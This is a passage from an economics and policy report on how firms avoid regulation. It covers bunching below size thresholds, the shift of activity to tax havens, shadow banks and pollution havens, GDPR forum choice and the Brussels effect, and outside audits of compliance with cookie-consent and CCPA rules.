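At most of these thresholds, only a minority of firms bunch just below the cutoff. In Dharmapala's data, the excess below $75 million was about 12% of the observations in the range, or 12 companies a year. Companies can also leave the reach of Sarbanes-Oxley by selling to private buyers, who took over about 12 more small public companies a year after the law than before it.

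The bunching also faded. Of the 151 extra observations, 146 date from 2003 to 2009. The estimate for 2010 to 2015 is only 5, and the data rule out more than 44. Several things could explain the decline:

- Complying may have become cheaper as companies and auditors gained experience. Regulators also introduced a new auditing standard in 2007, apparently to reduce costs.
- The companies that could most easily hold down their float may have outgrown the line.
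- Companies may have worried less about future rules. A company that crossed $75 million had to fall below $50 million to escape again, so it had reason to wait until it knew what the duties would be.

The costs that bunching implies are also lower than those that firms claim. Alvero, Ando and Xiao (2022), in *Watch What They Do, Not What They Say*, modelled the Dodd-Frank rules as a tax on profits and asked what tax rate would produce the bunching they observed. They estimated 0.41% for the rules that begin at $10 billion and another 0.11% for those that begin at $50 billion. With profits of 1.6% of assets, a $50 billion bank would pay

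$50 billion × 1.6% × 0.52% = $4.16 million a year

which is about the cost of 52 compliance officers. Estimates from surveys of banks are usually much higher. Banks have a reason to exaggerate, because regulators and legislators use such surveys to decide whether to relax the rules.

Securities law shows a similar gap between the costs companies report and the costs their behavior implies. Before the faster filing deadlines took effect, 46 companies with floats of around $75 million gave estimates of the cost of the deadlines, ranging from $12,500 to $5 million. In a CLS Blue Sky Blog summary of *Regulatory Costs of Being Public*, Ewens and colleagues say their bunching estimates are 10% to 70% lower than those from surveys and earlier research. Exaggeration is one reason for the difference. Another is that bunching reveals a rule's net cost, after subtracting any benefit to the company,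 such as cheaper funding from investors who trust its accounts, while survey respondents usually estimate the gross cost.

These costs still matter to small companies. In the published version of the paper, they are 1.2% to 1.8% of market value for companies near the three thresholds, according to Columbia Business School. But the paper estimates that regulation explains only about 7.3% of the decline in the number of companies going public, which many people in finance had blamed on regulation.

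### One large step or several small ones

The Congressional Research Service's *Over the Line* notes that a single size threshold is simple and objective. But such a threshold can create a "cliff" where many duties begin at once. A government can replace the cliff with several smaller steps, though the effect of doing so is not obvious.

Suppose a bank that stays x billion dollars below its natural size loses x² million dollars a year in profit, and that each $1 billion range of natural sizes contains ten banks. If one threshold imposes rules that cost each bank $4 million a year, the 20 banks with natural sizes up to $2 billion above it will shrink to avoid them. If four widely spaced thresholds each impose rules that cost $1 million a year, the ten banks with natural sizes up to $1 billion above each threshold will shrink, for a total of 40.

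**Table 12. The same rules introduced in one step or four**

| Outcome | One $4 million step | Four $1 million steps |
|---|---|---|
| Banks that shrink to stay below a line | 20 | 40 |
| Average amount by which they shrink | $1 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Total reduction in assets | $20 billion | $20 billion |
| Profit lost by shrinking, per year | $27 million | $13 million |
| Compliance costs avoided, per year | $80 million | $40 million |

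In this example, smaller steps double the number of banks that bunch below a threshold. But each of these banks shrinks half as far and avoids only a quarter of the rules, so the total regulation that banks avoid falls by half. Someone who counted only the banks just below each threshold would wrongly conclude that the smaller steps had made avoidance worse.

American regulators made a change of this kind in 2019. Under Dodd-Frank, many additional rules had begun at $50 billion. The new framework, in force since 2020, replaced that threshold with new ones at $100 billion, $250 billion and $700 billion, and a separate category for the banks most important to the global financial system. In the Cleveland Fed's *The Effect of Size Thresholds on Large Banks* (2026), Siedlarek and Wang used data from 2016 to 2023 to compare bank sizes before and after the change.

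Banks bunched less below $50 billion once that threshold was gone. The share of observations between $40 billion and $60 billion that were below $50 billion fell from about three quarters, and banks grew past $50 billion about twice as often as before. Bunching appeared below two of the new thresholds, where there had been little or none. It was clear just below $100 billion and weaker below $250 billion. There were too few banks near $700 billion to tell whether they bunched there.

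Banks still grew past the new thresholds. Five banks crossed $100 billion after the change, compared with four before it, and four crossed $250 billion, compared with two. With so few banks, these differences could easily be due to chance. Pandemic relief payments and inflation also enlarged banks' balance sheets in those years, which would have pushed some of them over any threshold.

The 2019 reform also loosened the rules for all but the largest banks, and exempted those with $50 billion to $100 billion in assets from most of the additional duties. The decline in bunching at $50 billion therefore shows that firms stop avoiding a threshold when crossing it adds few duties. It is weaker evidence that spreading the same duties across several thresholds reduces avoidance overall. Alvero and colleagues likewise found less bunching at the Dodd-Frank thresholds after Congress relaxed the rules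 in 2018.

In a second case, regulators created a middle category under the Community Reinvestment Act in 2005 for banks with $250 million to $1 billion in assets. These banks now faced the simplified lending test and one new test. Cespedes and colleagues report that bunching at $250 million disappeared and that none emerged at $1 billion. They suggest that banks near $1 billion had already paid for the staff and systems that the full set of tests required, so they had little to gain by staying below the new line. If that is right, a threshold's original level matters as well as its new one, because firms that have already built a compliance department have less reason to stay below a new threshold.

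### What makes bunching large or small

Siedlarek and Wang found more bunching at $100 billion than at $250 billion, and the difference in what each threshold requires helps explain why. A bank that reaches $100 billion faces, for the first time, stress tests run by its supervisor and rules on how much cash and easily sold assets it must hold. At $250 billion, most of the changes make existing duties stricter or more frequent. Crossing a threshold can also matter more than the immediate duties suggest if it is hard to reverse, as at the $75 million line.

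Firms bunch more when they can adjust the measured quantity easily and precisely. A bank can turn away deposits, but a company's float moves with its share price, so its managers can only aim for a range. Ewens and colleagues consider revenue much harder to manipulate than float. Firms have the most control over technical specifications they set in advance, such as the performance of AI chips that manufacturers designed to fit under American export limits, or the training compute of an AI model.

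The wording of a rule can make adjustment harder. Dodd-Frank counts the assets of a whole banking group, so a group can't avoid the rule by dividing itself into several banks of $9 billion. The timing of the measurement matters too. Under the 1995 reform, a bank counted as small if its assets were below $250 million at the end of either of the previous two years, so it could have kept that status by reducing its assets below that level every second December.

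Whether a firm stays below a threshold also depends on what it would gain by growing. Among the banks near $250 million, those with poorer investment opportunities slowed their growth the most. Most companies near the securities thresholds stayed below them for only a few years, and Ewens told Columbia Business School that a company's "ultimate goal is to grow".

Inflation makes it even harder to stay below a fixed threshold. American prices have risen by about 40% since the financial crisis, according to Marsh and Jacobs, so a bank with $10 billion today is about as large in real terms as one with $7 billion was then. A bank just below the threshold has to keep shrinking in real terms to stay there, and each year more banks cross it without any real growth.

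## Activity that moves to other countries or to less regulated firms

A bank that stays below $10 billion in assets avoids a rule by limiting its own growth. An activity can also escape a rule by moving to another country, or to domestic firms that the rule doesn't cover. This can happen without any firm deciding to move it, when unregulated competitors take over customers that regulated firms no longer serve. The strict country's own figures can then be misleading. If a steelworks closes there and a similar one opens abroad, national emissions fall and every remaining firm may comply, but world emissions stay the same.

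### How researchers measure movement

Some studies use data on pairs of countries, such as the deposits that French residents hold in Swiss banks, to test whether money moves from strict places to lax ones. Others compare firms or places that a new rule affected with similar unaffected ones, before and after the change. Still others use market shares to test whether lightly regulated firms grew most where the rules on their competitors tightened.

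A correlation between strict rules and outflows of money is weak evidence that the rules cause the outflows. Rich countries tend to have strict rules and a lot of money to invest abroad, so money would flow out of them even without those rules. A government may also tighten its rules in response to a boom in risky foreign lending, in which case the outflow caused the rules.

Comparing affected places with unaffected ones can overstate a rule's effect, because activity that moves between them lowers one figure and raises the other. Suppose two tax havens each hold $100 million of French deposits, and a treaty between France and the first haven leads depositors to move $10 million to the second. The havens now hold $90 million and $110 million. A researcher who treats the second haven as unaffected will conclude that the treaty reduced the first haven's deposits by 18%, when they fell by only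 10% and the total across both havens did not change.

### Banks that expand abroad

Most bank supervision is national, so a bank that finds its home rules costly can do more of its business elsewhere. Houston, Lin and Ma (2011), in *Regulatory Arbitrage and International Bank Flows*, studied how much banks from 26 countries lent to and invested in 120 others between 1996 and 2007. In simplified form, they estimated

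growth in foreign claims = a × strictness at home + b × strictness abroad + controls + country and year effects

where foreign claims are the loans and other assets that one country's banks hold in another. If banks are escaping regulation, a should be positive and b negative, and the results showed both. When a country's capital rules were one standard deviation stricter, its banks' foreign claims grew 1.05 percentage points faster per year, and foreign banks' claims on that country grew 0.77 points more slowly. These are large effects, because average growth was only 2.9%.

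The country effects remove fixed differences between countries, and the researchers also controlled for growth opportunities. They acknowledge they can't fully rule out reverse causality. Because their data cover only foreign business, the researchers can't tell whether the banks lent less at home.

Lax rules alone did not attract much money. Differences in regulation had a much larger effect when the receiving country had an advanced economy and strong property and creditor rights. Houston and colleagues therefore see less danger of a "race to the bottom", in which countries compete by loosening their rules, but they still worry that banks can weaken attempts to limit risk.

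Taboada (2015), in *Regulatory Arbitrage and Cross-Border Bank Acquisitions*, summarises a study with Andrew Karolyi that takes a more favourable view of regulatory arbitrage. In 916 cross-border bank takeovers from 1995 to 2012, buyers tended to come from countries with stricter rules than the target's country, but they did not necessarily pick the countries with the weakest regulation. The target's share price also rose more when the buyer came from a stricter country. Karolyi and Taboada infer that the buyers were escaping costly restrictions and bringing better supervision with them.

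Share prices are weak evidence on this point because they measure what shareholders gain. A takeover that let a bank take more risk at taxpayers' expense could also raise them. Later studies measured risk more directly and reached different conclusions. *Cross-Border Bank Flows and Systemic Risk* (Karolyi, Sedunov and Taboada, 2023) found that systemic risk in the receiving country was lower when more foreign bank money came in, especially from countries with stricter rules. *Foreign Investment, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Risk of U.S. Banking Organizations* (Frame, Mihov and Sanz) found that American banking groups were more likely to have subsidiaries in countries with weak supervision, and that groups with such subsidiaries were riskier. Both can be right, since the first study measured risk in the receiving country and the second measured it in the parent group.

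### Mortgages that moved to shadow banks

Lending can also move to less regulated firms within the same country. Shadow banks are lenders that don't take deposits, so many banking rules don't apply to them. Their share of new American home loans nearly doubled between 2007 and 2015, according to *Fintech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Rise of Shadow Banks* (Buchak, Matvos and colleagues, 2018). Regulators tightened capital requirements and other rules for banks in those years, but online lending also improved, so stricter rules may not explain all of the growth.

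The researchers compared counties to separate the effects of regulation and technology. Banks cut lending more where the new rules burdened them more, and shadow banks replaced part of that lending. To isolate the effect of technology, the researchers compared online lenders with other shadow banks, which face the same light rules. In their model of the market, regulation explained about 60% of the growth in shadow banks and technology about 30%.

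These percentages are less certain than the direction of the effect. In one test, Buchak and colleagues studied lawsuits over the financial crisis, which were mainly against traditional banks. Shadow banks gained 6.5 percentage points more market share in a county with average exposure to the lawsuits than in one with none. The estimate dropped to about 2.3 points when the researchers controlled for the share of big banks in each county. Pandolfo, Acker and An (2025), in *Interest Rates and Nonbank Market Share in the U.S. Mortgage Market*, found that banks also lose market share when interest rates are low, as they were for most of the years after the crisis.

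Nonbank companies have continued to gain share, making 51% of the loans in federally backed mortgage securities in 2014 and 76% in 2024, according to *Nonbank Mortgage Companies* (2026), a report by Congress's audit agency, the GAO. Experts told the GAO that banks' share had been unusually high just after the financial crisis, so part of the change may be a return to normal.

No federal regulator comprehensively supervises the safety and soundness of these nonbank lenders. They rely on short-term credit that may be withdrawn in a downturn, and the failure of a large one could disrupt the market and cost the government money. Stricter capital rules may have made banks safer while moving some of the risk to companies with fewer reserves. The growth of nonbanks also has benefits, because they make a larger share of loans to lower-income borrowers than to high-income borrowers.

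### Deposits that moved between tax havens

In 2009, the G20 group of large economies threatened tax havens with sanctions unless each signed at least 12 treaties to exchange bank information. The havens signed more than 300 by the end of the year, but almost a third were with other havens and did nothing to help the countries losing tax revenue.

Johannesen and Zucman (2014), in *The End of Bank Secrecy*, used confidential data on deposits in 13 havens to find out what depositors did. They estimated

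ln(deposits) = β × (treaty in force between the two countries) + country-pair effects + quarter effects

A treaty between a tax haven and another country, such as Switzerland and France, reduced that country's deposits in the haven's banks by about 11%. Companies owned some of these deposits and had no reason to react to the treaty. If tax evaders owned about half of the deposits, as Johannesen and Zucman assume, the evaders' deposits fell by about 22%.

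Much of this money appears to have gone to other havens. Each additional treaty France signed raised French deposits by about 1.2% in every haven that had no treaty with France. Total deposits in tax havens stayed at around $2.7 trillion from 2007 to 2011. Cyprus signed only two treaties that met the official standard and its deposits grew by 60%, while Guernsey signed 19 and its deposits fell by 15%. Other events also affected both places, but the comparison of country pairs also suggests that money moved between havens.

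Governments then tried a broader agreement, the Common Reporting Standard, which countries began to implement in 2016. Under it, banks report foreigners' accounts every year, and tax authorities pass the information to the owner's home country. *Cross border tax evasion after the common reporting standard* (Casi, Spengel and Stage, 2020) found that the standard reduced cross-border deposits in havens by 11.5% in the short term. The paper estimated this decline at about $45 billion and found that deposits in the United States, the only major economy outside the agreement, rose by about $55 billion.

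**Table 13. Two attempts to end bank secrecy**

| | Treaties signed from 2009 | Common Reporting Standard |
|---|---|---|
| What tax authorities receive | Information about a named suspect, on request | Information about all reportable accounts, every year |
| Participation | 300 or so treaties in 2009, out of about 11,000 possible | 118 tax administrations by 2022 |
| Where money went | Havens without a treaty | The United States and British property, among other places |
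| Effect on hidden wealth | No sign that holders of Swiss accounts declared more | In Denmark, about 70% of the offshore tax gap closed |

The last row matters most for tax collection. *From Tax Secrecy to Tax Transparency* (Parrinello 2026) reports that the amount of wealth held offshore has not fallen since the new standard began. Much of it stayed where it was but became visible to the owners' tax authorities, an improvement that a measure of movement alone would have missed.

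The Danish result may not apply elsewhere. Oxford University Centre for Business Taxation's *The Compliance Effects of Automatic Information Exchange* warns that countries with less capacity to process the reports may gain less. The wealth that havens report is also about 40% below independent estimates of what they hold. Parrinello describes several gaps that could explain the shortfall. The standard did not cover property, and about 9% of the money that left havens between 2013 and 2016 went into British real estate. Banks can also pass the reporting duty to small investment firms, some of which the account holders control. At one bank on the Isle of Man, this arrangement covered 81% of the wealth of clients from participating countries.

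### Pollution havens and carbon leakage

Economists call the tendency of stricter environmental rules to push production abroad the pollution haven effect. For greenhouse gases, they measure

leakage rate = rise in emissions abroad ÷ cut in emissions at home

If a carbon tax cuts emissions by 100 tonnes at home and raises them by 14 tonnes abroad, the leakage rate is 14% and global emissions fall by 86 tonnes. A 2014 review by Branger and Quirion found an average leakage rate of 14% across economic models in which some countries limit emissions and the others do not. Most estimates were between 5% and 25%.

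Studies of actual trade and investment mostly find small effects. In *Unmasking the Pollution Haven Effect* (2008), Levinson and Taylor examined 130 American industries from 1977 to 1986. Net imports from Canada and Mexico rose most in the industries where pollution control costs rose most, but those rising costs explained only about 10% of the growth in trade for the average industry. Hanna (2010) found that American multinationals whose plants came under stricter air pollution rules increased their foreign assets by about 5% and their foreign output by about 9%, though not disproportionately in poor countries.

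The evidence on climate policy is mixed. Aichele and Felbermayr, in *Kyoto and Carbon Leakage* (2015), found that countries with binding targets under the Kyoto Protocol imported about 8% more carbon from countries without them, counting the carbon emitted in making the imported goods. China's exports were growing rapidly in the same years, which makes the treaty's effect harder to isolate. Naegele and Zaklan (2019) and a study of multinational companies by Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2022) found no evidence that the EU's carbon market had shifted manufacturing abroad. But carbon prices were low for much of the period they studied, and many factories received free permits, so these results don't show what a high price would do.

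A small average effect can hide serious harm in one industry. An American limit on lead in the air ten times stricter than the old one took effect in 2009. Tanaka, Teshima and Verhoogen (2022) found that more used car batteries then went to Mexico for recycling, and that babies born near the Mexican recycling plants became more likely to have a low birth weight.

### Hazardous work in separate companies

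A firm can also move a dangerous activity into a separate company. Suppose an activity has a 1% chance each year of causing $500 million in damage. A large company that can pay in full faces an expected cost of $5 million a year. A subsidiary with only $10 million in assets can't lose more than that, so its expected cost is $100,000 a year. If the courts don't make the parent pay the rest, the group has much less reason to be careful.

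Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, argued that this incentive is strongest for hazards that take many years to cause disease, such as workplace chemicals. By the time victims sue, a small company may have closed or have little money to pay them. Ringleb and Wiggins linked changes in American liability law in the early 1970s to the entry of more small corporations into risky industries. This evidence is indirect, because new small firms can appear for many other reasons.

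A 1998 US Supreme Court decision provided a cleaner test because it gave some parent companies more protection from their subsidiaries' environmental cleanup costs, but changed little where courts already applied a similar standard. In *The Limits of Limited Liability*, Akey and Appel found that the affected subsidiaries' toxic emissions rose by 5% to 9%. The subsidiaries spent less on pollution control, and the study found no sign that companies had moved production between plants. Legal separation between a parent and its subsidiary can therefore increase harm even if the activity stays in the same place.

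Other companies sell their polluting plants. Duchin, Gao and Xu (2025), in *Sustainability or Greenwashing*, found that the buyers faced weaker environmental pressure and often already did business with the seller. Pollution did not fall after the sales, although the sellers received better environmental ratings and had lower compliance costs.

### Ireland and the GDPR

Companies sometimes gain more from a weaker regulator than from a weaker law. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since 2018, gives the lead role in cross-border cases to the regulator in the country where a company has its main European establishment. For Meta, Google, Apple and several other technology companies, that country is Ireland.

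Critics accuse the Irish Data Protection Commission of being slow and lenient. In 2021, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, calculated that the commission had left 98% of its major European cases unresolved. The commission disputed the figures and has since issued several of the largest GDPR fines. Its defenders point out that it has an unusually large number of complex cases.

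Cases that went to the European Data Protection Board, where all the national authorities vote, provide better evidence of leniency. In December 2020, Ireland proposed to fine WhatsApp €30 million to €50 million. The board required a tougher approach, and the final fine in 2021 was €225 million. In July 2022, Ireland proposed to stop Meta from sending Europeans' data to the United States but not to fine it. The board insisted on a fine, which came to €1.2 billion in May 2023. These were contested cases, so they may not be typical of Ireland's decisions.

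Google and Facebook set up their European headquarters in Ireland years before the GDPR, and Ireland also offered low corporate taxes and an English-speaking workforce. So even if Ireland was lenient, the companies may have chosen it for other reasons. The EU AI Act mostly removes the option of choosing a lenient country for general-purpose models by making the European Commission their enforcer.

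### Services withdrawn from Europe

The GDPR also covers companies outside Europe that offer services to people in it, so a company can't avoid the rules by moving its head office, though it can by leaving the European market. When the regulation took effect, the *Los Angeles Times* and the *Chicago Tribune* blocked European readers, and more than 1,000 American news sites were still unavailable in Europe two months later, according to Nieman Lab.

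Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019. They estimate that GDPR caused about a third of the available apps to disappear and halved the number of new ones. Similar apps that GDPR did not affect are hard to find, so other changes in the store could explain part of the drop.

A company that stops serving Europeans breaks no rule, so this is exit rather than evasion. The company no longer exposes them to whatever the rule was meant to prevent, but they lose the service. Sometimes the service is only delayed. Meta launched its social network Threads in the United States in July 2023 and in the EU five months later, and AI companies have held back some models in a similar way.

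### The Brussels effect

Strict rules can also spread. The legal scholar Anu Bradford introduced the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 for the way EU rules shape business around the world without any treaty. Bradford argues that this happens when a strict regulator has a large market and the capacity to enforce its rules, when the people or things it regulates can't easily move away, and when companies find it impractical or expensive to make different versions for different markets.

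Suppose a company earns $200 million a year in Europe, and following a European rule there would cost it $50 million. It will stay in Europe. Applying the rule everywhere would cost another $20 million, while running a separate European version would cost $30 million, so it will adopt the rule worldwide. If a separate version cost only $5 million, it would follow the rule only in Europe. If it earned only $40 million in Europe, it would leave.

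Companies have responded to EU rules by extending the changes worldwide, limiting them to the EU, or moving users out of the rules' reach. Microsoft said in 2018 that it would extend the main GDPR rights to its customers worldwide. Apple switched its new iPhones to the USB-C charging port in every country after the EU required a common charger. But when an EU competition law made Apple allow rival app stores on the iPhone, it at first allowed them only in the EU. Reuters reported in April 2018 that Facebook was changing its terms so that 1.5 billion users outside Europe would have their agreements with its American company instead of its Irish one, which took them out of the GDPR's reach.

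In *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022) followed more than 110,000 websites and found that sites sent less data to outside technology companies after the GDPR took effect, even if the law did not bind them. The study covers only the first six months, so it can't show whether the change lasted. It also measures only one practice, and a company may follow the cheap parts of a rule worldwide but follow the expensive parts only in Europe.

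### What predicts movement

How easily an activity can move matters more than the cost of the rule alone. Depositors can transfer money in a day, while a cement works needs a quarry and nearby customers. In *Footloose and Pollution-Free* (2005), Ederington, Levinson and Minier found that the American industries with the highest pollution control costs tended to be the hardest to move, which helps explain why the average pollution haven effect is small. Mortgages moved to shadow banks partly because these lenders could sell the loans quickly. In later work, Buchak and colleagues found that disruptions to the market for such loans affected lending much more than changes in banks' capital requirements did.

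Whether firms can escape a rule by moving also depends on whether it applies where they produce or where they sell. A limit on factory emissions applies where the factory is, so the owner can escape it by producing abroad and shipping the goods back. A rule on products or services applies where the customer is, so the firm can escape it only by giving up the sales. Governments can sometimes convert one kind of rule into the other. Since January 2026, the EU has applied a carbon charge to imports of steel, cement and some other goods, based on the emissions from making them. In the models that Branger and Quirion reviewed, charges of this kind reduced average leakage from 14% to 6%.

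When another country joins, people who still want to hide money have fewer places to put it, so each remaining outsider can attract more of it. The last few countries therefore have the strongest reason to stay out, which is why Johannesen and Zucman favour a single "big bang" agreement over a gradual series of treaties. Countries also have to enforce what they sign. Research that Parrinello cites found that the new reporting standard increased the money returning from havens by up to 73% where countries enforced it strongly, and had no effect where enforcement was weak.

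## Outside audits of compliance with data protection and algorithm audit laws

Anyone can open a website and record what it does, so researchers can check compliance with privacy laws without a company's help. Most use a crawler, a program that visits thousands of sites and logs their buttons, cookies and network traffic. These audits have found a lot of noncompliance. However, most tested one rule at one point in time, usually a rule that regulators hardly enforced, so they can't show whether a stricter or laxer rule would have worked better. Only a few followed the same sites as the rule or its enforcement changed.

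### Consent to cookies in Europe

European law requires websites to get consent before they store tracking cookies, small files that let advertisers recognise a visitor. Under the GDPR, people must be able to give or refuse consent freely, which most regulators take to mean that refusing must be as easy as accepting. Sites usually ask through a banner, which many get from a specialist supplier.

*Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues, 2020) examined consent banners from the five leading suppliers on popular British sites. Only 11.8% of the sites met the paper's three minimum conditions: visitors must take some action to consent, rejecting everything must be as easy as accepting everything, and no optional box may be already ticked. In a separate experiment with 40 people, removing the reject button from the banner's first page raised the rate of consent to tracking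 by 22 to 23 percentage points.

Later audits used larger samples and examined what sites did as well as what their banners said. Bollinger and colleagues (2022) compared the cookies that sites set with those their banners declared. Bouhoula and colleagues (2024) used software to refuse consent and classify the cookies that sites set anyway. *Breaking the illusion* (2025) checked web forms that ask for consent. *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Cookie Notice Privacy and Accessibility* (2026) counted the requests that sites sent to tracking companies before and after a visitor made a choice.

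**Table 14. Audits of consent under the GDPR**

| Audit | Sample | What counted as failing | Share failing | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nouwens and colleagues | 680 British sites | Breaking any of three conditions | 88% | Leaves out banners from other suppliers |
| Bollinger and colleagues | Almost 30,000 sites | At least one potential violation | 94.7% | Counts a small fault the same as a serious one |
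| Bouhoula and colleagues | Sites with a reject option, from a crawl of about 97,000 | Advertising or analytics cookies after a refusal | 65.4% | Software has to infer each cookie's purpose |
| *Breaking the illusion* | 3,598 forms on 5,823 sites | At least one violation in the form | 94.1% | Tool caught about 99% of violations in tests |
| *A Large-Scale Evaluation* | Sites where the crawler completed a refusal | More tracker requests after refusing than before | 62% | Ordinary page activity can add requests |

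The failure rates depend heavily on the test and are a poor measure of how much tracking takes place. In the 2026 crawl, sites with a banner sent an average of 43.4 tracker requests before the visitor made a choice, 218.5 after the visitor accepted, and 44.5 after refusal. Refusing therefore led to about 80% fewer requests than accepting, even though 62% of sites failed the test. It did little to reduce the tracking that began before the visitor chose.

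*When the Abyss Looks Back* (2026) found an option to withdraw consent on only 58% of EU sites, although the GDPR requires withdrawing consent to be as easy as giving it.

### Banners before and after enforcement

In *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance*, Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues (2026) used web archives to track how banners changed between September 2018 and September 2024. They checked 11,364 sites with national addresses (such as .fr) from 30 European countries at 25 points in that period. Among the 2,479 sites that had a banner throughout, the number that let visitors either accept or refuse rose from 73 (2.9%) to 760 (30.7%).

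The software made many mistakes. For every 100 banners that lacked a reject button, it correctly flagged about 65 and wrongly flagged about 6 that had one. It also failed to detect many banners because the archives had not saved every part of a page. The share of banners it failed to detect rose from about 41% to 50% over the six years, too small a change to explain a tenfold increase in reject buttons.

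The GDPR's text did not change in those years, but regulators clarified what it required and began to punish violations. France's regulator, the CNIL, fined Google and Facebook a total of €210 million on 31 December 2021 because refusing cookies on their sites took more clicks than accepting them. The CNIL did not have to wait for Ireland to act, because cookie rules come from an older directive that national authorities enforce themselves. Dimova and colleagues report that 16% more French sites were compliant in March 2022, and another 22% by September. They saw no similar jump after the CNIL published its recommendation in January 2020, or when the grace period for following it ended in March 2021.

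Reject buttons also spread quickly in other countries in 2022, so the fines may not explain all of the French increase. Google changed its banner across the EU that spring, and the campaign group noyb had been filing complaints since 2021. Noyb first wrote to about 500 sites that used banners from OneTrust, a large supplier, and 42% of them fixed their problems within about three months. The share of all OneTrust banners with a reject option rose from 33% in March 2021 to 47% in December 2022.

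Across 23 countries, sites complied more where regulators had brought more cookie cases (a correlation of 0.42) and where they had published guidance (0.62). These correlations don't prove that cases or guidance raised compliance, because countries that care more about privacy may have both stricter regulators and more careful companies. Slovakia reached 43% compliance without any recorded cases or guidance. One of the study's authors also works for the CNIL, though others can check the method.

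The suppliers of banners changed less than the sites that used them. Regulators had mainly pursued the sites. None of the major suppliers ever had a reject button on all its banners, while sites that made their own banners improved over the same period.

Overall, stronger enforcement of an existing law seems to have raised compliance, as Gray and Shimshack found for pollution.

### Who has to offer an opt-out in California

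The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA), in force since January 2020, lets companies collect data by default. Those that sell it must let people opt out, and the original law required a homepage link titled "Do Not Sell My Personal Information". The law covered for-profit businesses that met any of three criteria:

- annual revenue of at least $25 million;
- personal data on at least 50,000 Californians sold each year;
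- at least half of revenue from selling Californians' data.

A crawler can detect whether a site has the required opt-out link, but not the company's revenue or how much data it sells. *(Un)clear and (In)conspicuous* (O'Connor et al., 2020) therefore examined only sites that admitted to selling data, which 41.4% of the 500 most popular sites did. Of these, 97.1% offered some way to opt out, but only 83.6% had the required link on the homepage. The true failure rate could be higher than 16.4%, because companies that ignore the law may also be less willing to admit that they sell data.

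Van Nortwick and Wilson (2022), in *Setting the Bar Low*, studied far more sites and so had to estimate which ones the law covered. They used a marketing firm's visitor estimates as a proxy for the 50,000-person criterion and treated advertising or tracking code as a sign that a site sold data. They found the link on 9,838 of 497,870 English-language homepages (2%), but many of the sites without it were probably exempt.

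Both proxies are rough. If one in nine of a site's visitors lives in California, the site reaches 50,000 Californians at 450,000 visitors, and a modest error in the visitor estimate can misclassify a site near that size. A company with few visitors may also be covered because of its revenue. A business that doesn't sell data can omit the link if its privacy policy says it doesn't sell data, which in effect lets it certify its own exemption. Van Nortwick and Wilson still concluded that thousands of popular sites without the link were probably covered.

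Even small errors matter when so few sites have the link. The two researchers manually checked 250 pages where the crawler had found no link, and five had one. If the same 2% error rate applied to all 488,000 such pages, the crawler would have missed almost 10,000 links, about as many as it found.

Tran, Mehrotra and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Compliance with the California Consumer Privacy Act Over Space and Time*, used company revenue instead of visitor numbers to judge which sites the law covered. They checked 1,016 sites twice a month from January to July 2023. Of 496 sites whose American owners had revenue of at least $25 million, 349 (70%) showed the opt-out link at some point. Fewer than 30% of the remaining 147 stated that they didn't sell personal data. Some of the others offered an opt-out elsewhere, such as in the privacy policy, and some did not mention the right to opt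 out at all.

The link also appeared on 190 of 360 commercial sites with lower revenue. Some of these companies may have met one of the other two criteria, and others may have complied voluntarily. Researchers would overstate noncompliance if they assumed that every site without a link was violating the law. They would also need to account for voluntary compliance to judge correctly whom the law affects.

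### A law that became stricter and narrower

In January 2023, California tightened the CCPA by extending the right to opt out from the sale of data to its sharing for advertising, and by requiring new wording for the opt-out link. It also loosened the law by raising one threshold for coverage from 50,000 people to 100,000, and by letting companies drop the link if they honoured an automatic opt-out signal from the visitor's browser.

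Many sites did not adopt the stricter wording. Tran and colleagues visited 428 sites with a link in July 2023 and found that a third still used the old title. About 45% failed the new requirements for the link's appearance once other faults, such as a missing icon, are included. A site that had met the old wording and changed nothing became noncompliant, like the factories whose emissions stayed the same when the limit fell. Visitors to such a site could still find a link, so the extra harm was probably small.

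The higher size threshold may have mattered more. Charatan and Birrell crawled 25,000 popular sites every month from November 2022 to November 2023 for *Two Steps Forward and One Step Back* (2023). About 24% of the 2,429 sites that had an opt-out link at the start later had no opt-out that the crawler could detect. Charatan and Birrell believe these sites had data on between 50,000 and 100,000 Californians and removed the link because the law no longer covered them.

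They could not observe how many Californians each site dealt with, so this explanation is an inference. Some sites may have stopped selling data or broken the law. Others may have renamed the link, which the crawler could miss because it recognised only certain phrases. A manual check of 100 sites found that the crawler had missed three links, two of which had unusual titles. Three misses is a low error rate across all 100 sites but a high one among the roughly one in ten that have a link.

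Some companies removed opt-outs from their sites, but others started offering them, and the total number of sites with some form of opt-out rose from 2,452 to 2,987. A study that counted only the total would have missed the removals.

Global Privacy Control is a browser signal that tells each site a person visits not to sell or share their data. Charatan and Birrell found that the number of sites acknowledging it rose from 235 in November 2022 to 715 in January 2023, when the amended law took effect. The number then grew slowly to 814, with no jump when enforcement began in July. This is one of the few before-and-after results in which new legal requirements seem to have changed behavior before anyone enforced them, although most of the 25,000 sites gave no sign of responding. The test also relied on a code that sites use to tell advertising partners about a visitor's choice, and a site could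 change the code and keep selling the data.

In *PrivAudit*, Dawoud, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2026) examined the cookies set by 602 sites that the CCPA covers and 396 that it does not, visiting them in mid-2025 with and without an opt-out signal. The covered sites had better privacy policies, with 77% describing a way to opt out, compared with 57% of the others. But advertising cookies were common in both groups. Among covered sites that promised to honour the signal, 39% set just as many advertising cookies with the signal as without it.

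Dawoud and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove a violation, because the law restricts selling and sharing data but doesn't ban cookies. The two groups also differ in size and business model, so the comparison can't isolate the law's effect. The comparison does suggest that companies can improve how they describe their practices more than they improve the practices themselves.

### Data brokers missing from state registers

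Data brokers collect and sell information about people with whom they have no direct relationship. Vermont, California, Texas and Oregon require them to register with the state. A company that should be on a register but isn't is difficult to find, because the register contains no trace of it.

The campaign groups Privacy Rights Clearinghouse and the Electronic Frontier Foundation compared the states' lists. In April 2025 they collected the registrations from all four states, including an older Californian register, and combined entries that belonged to the same group of companies. This produced 750 brokers that had registered in at least one state. They then checked which of the 750 each state lacked, and published the results in Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Why Are Hundreds of Data Brokers not Registering with States?*

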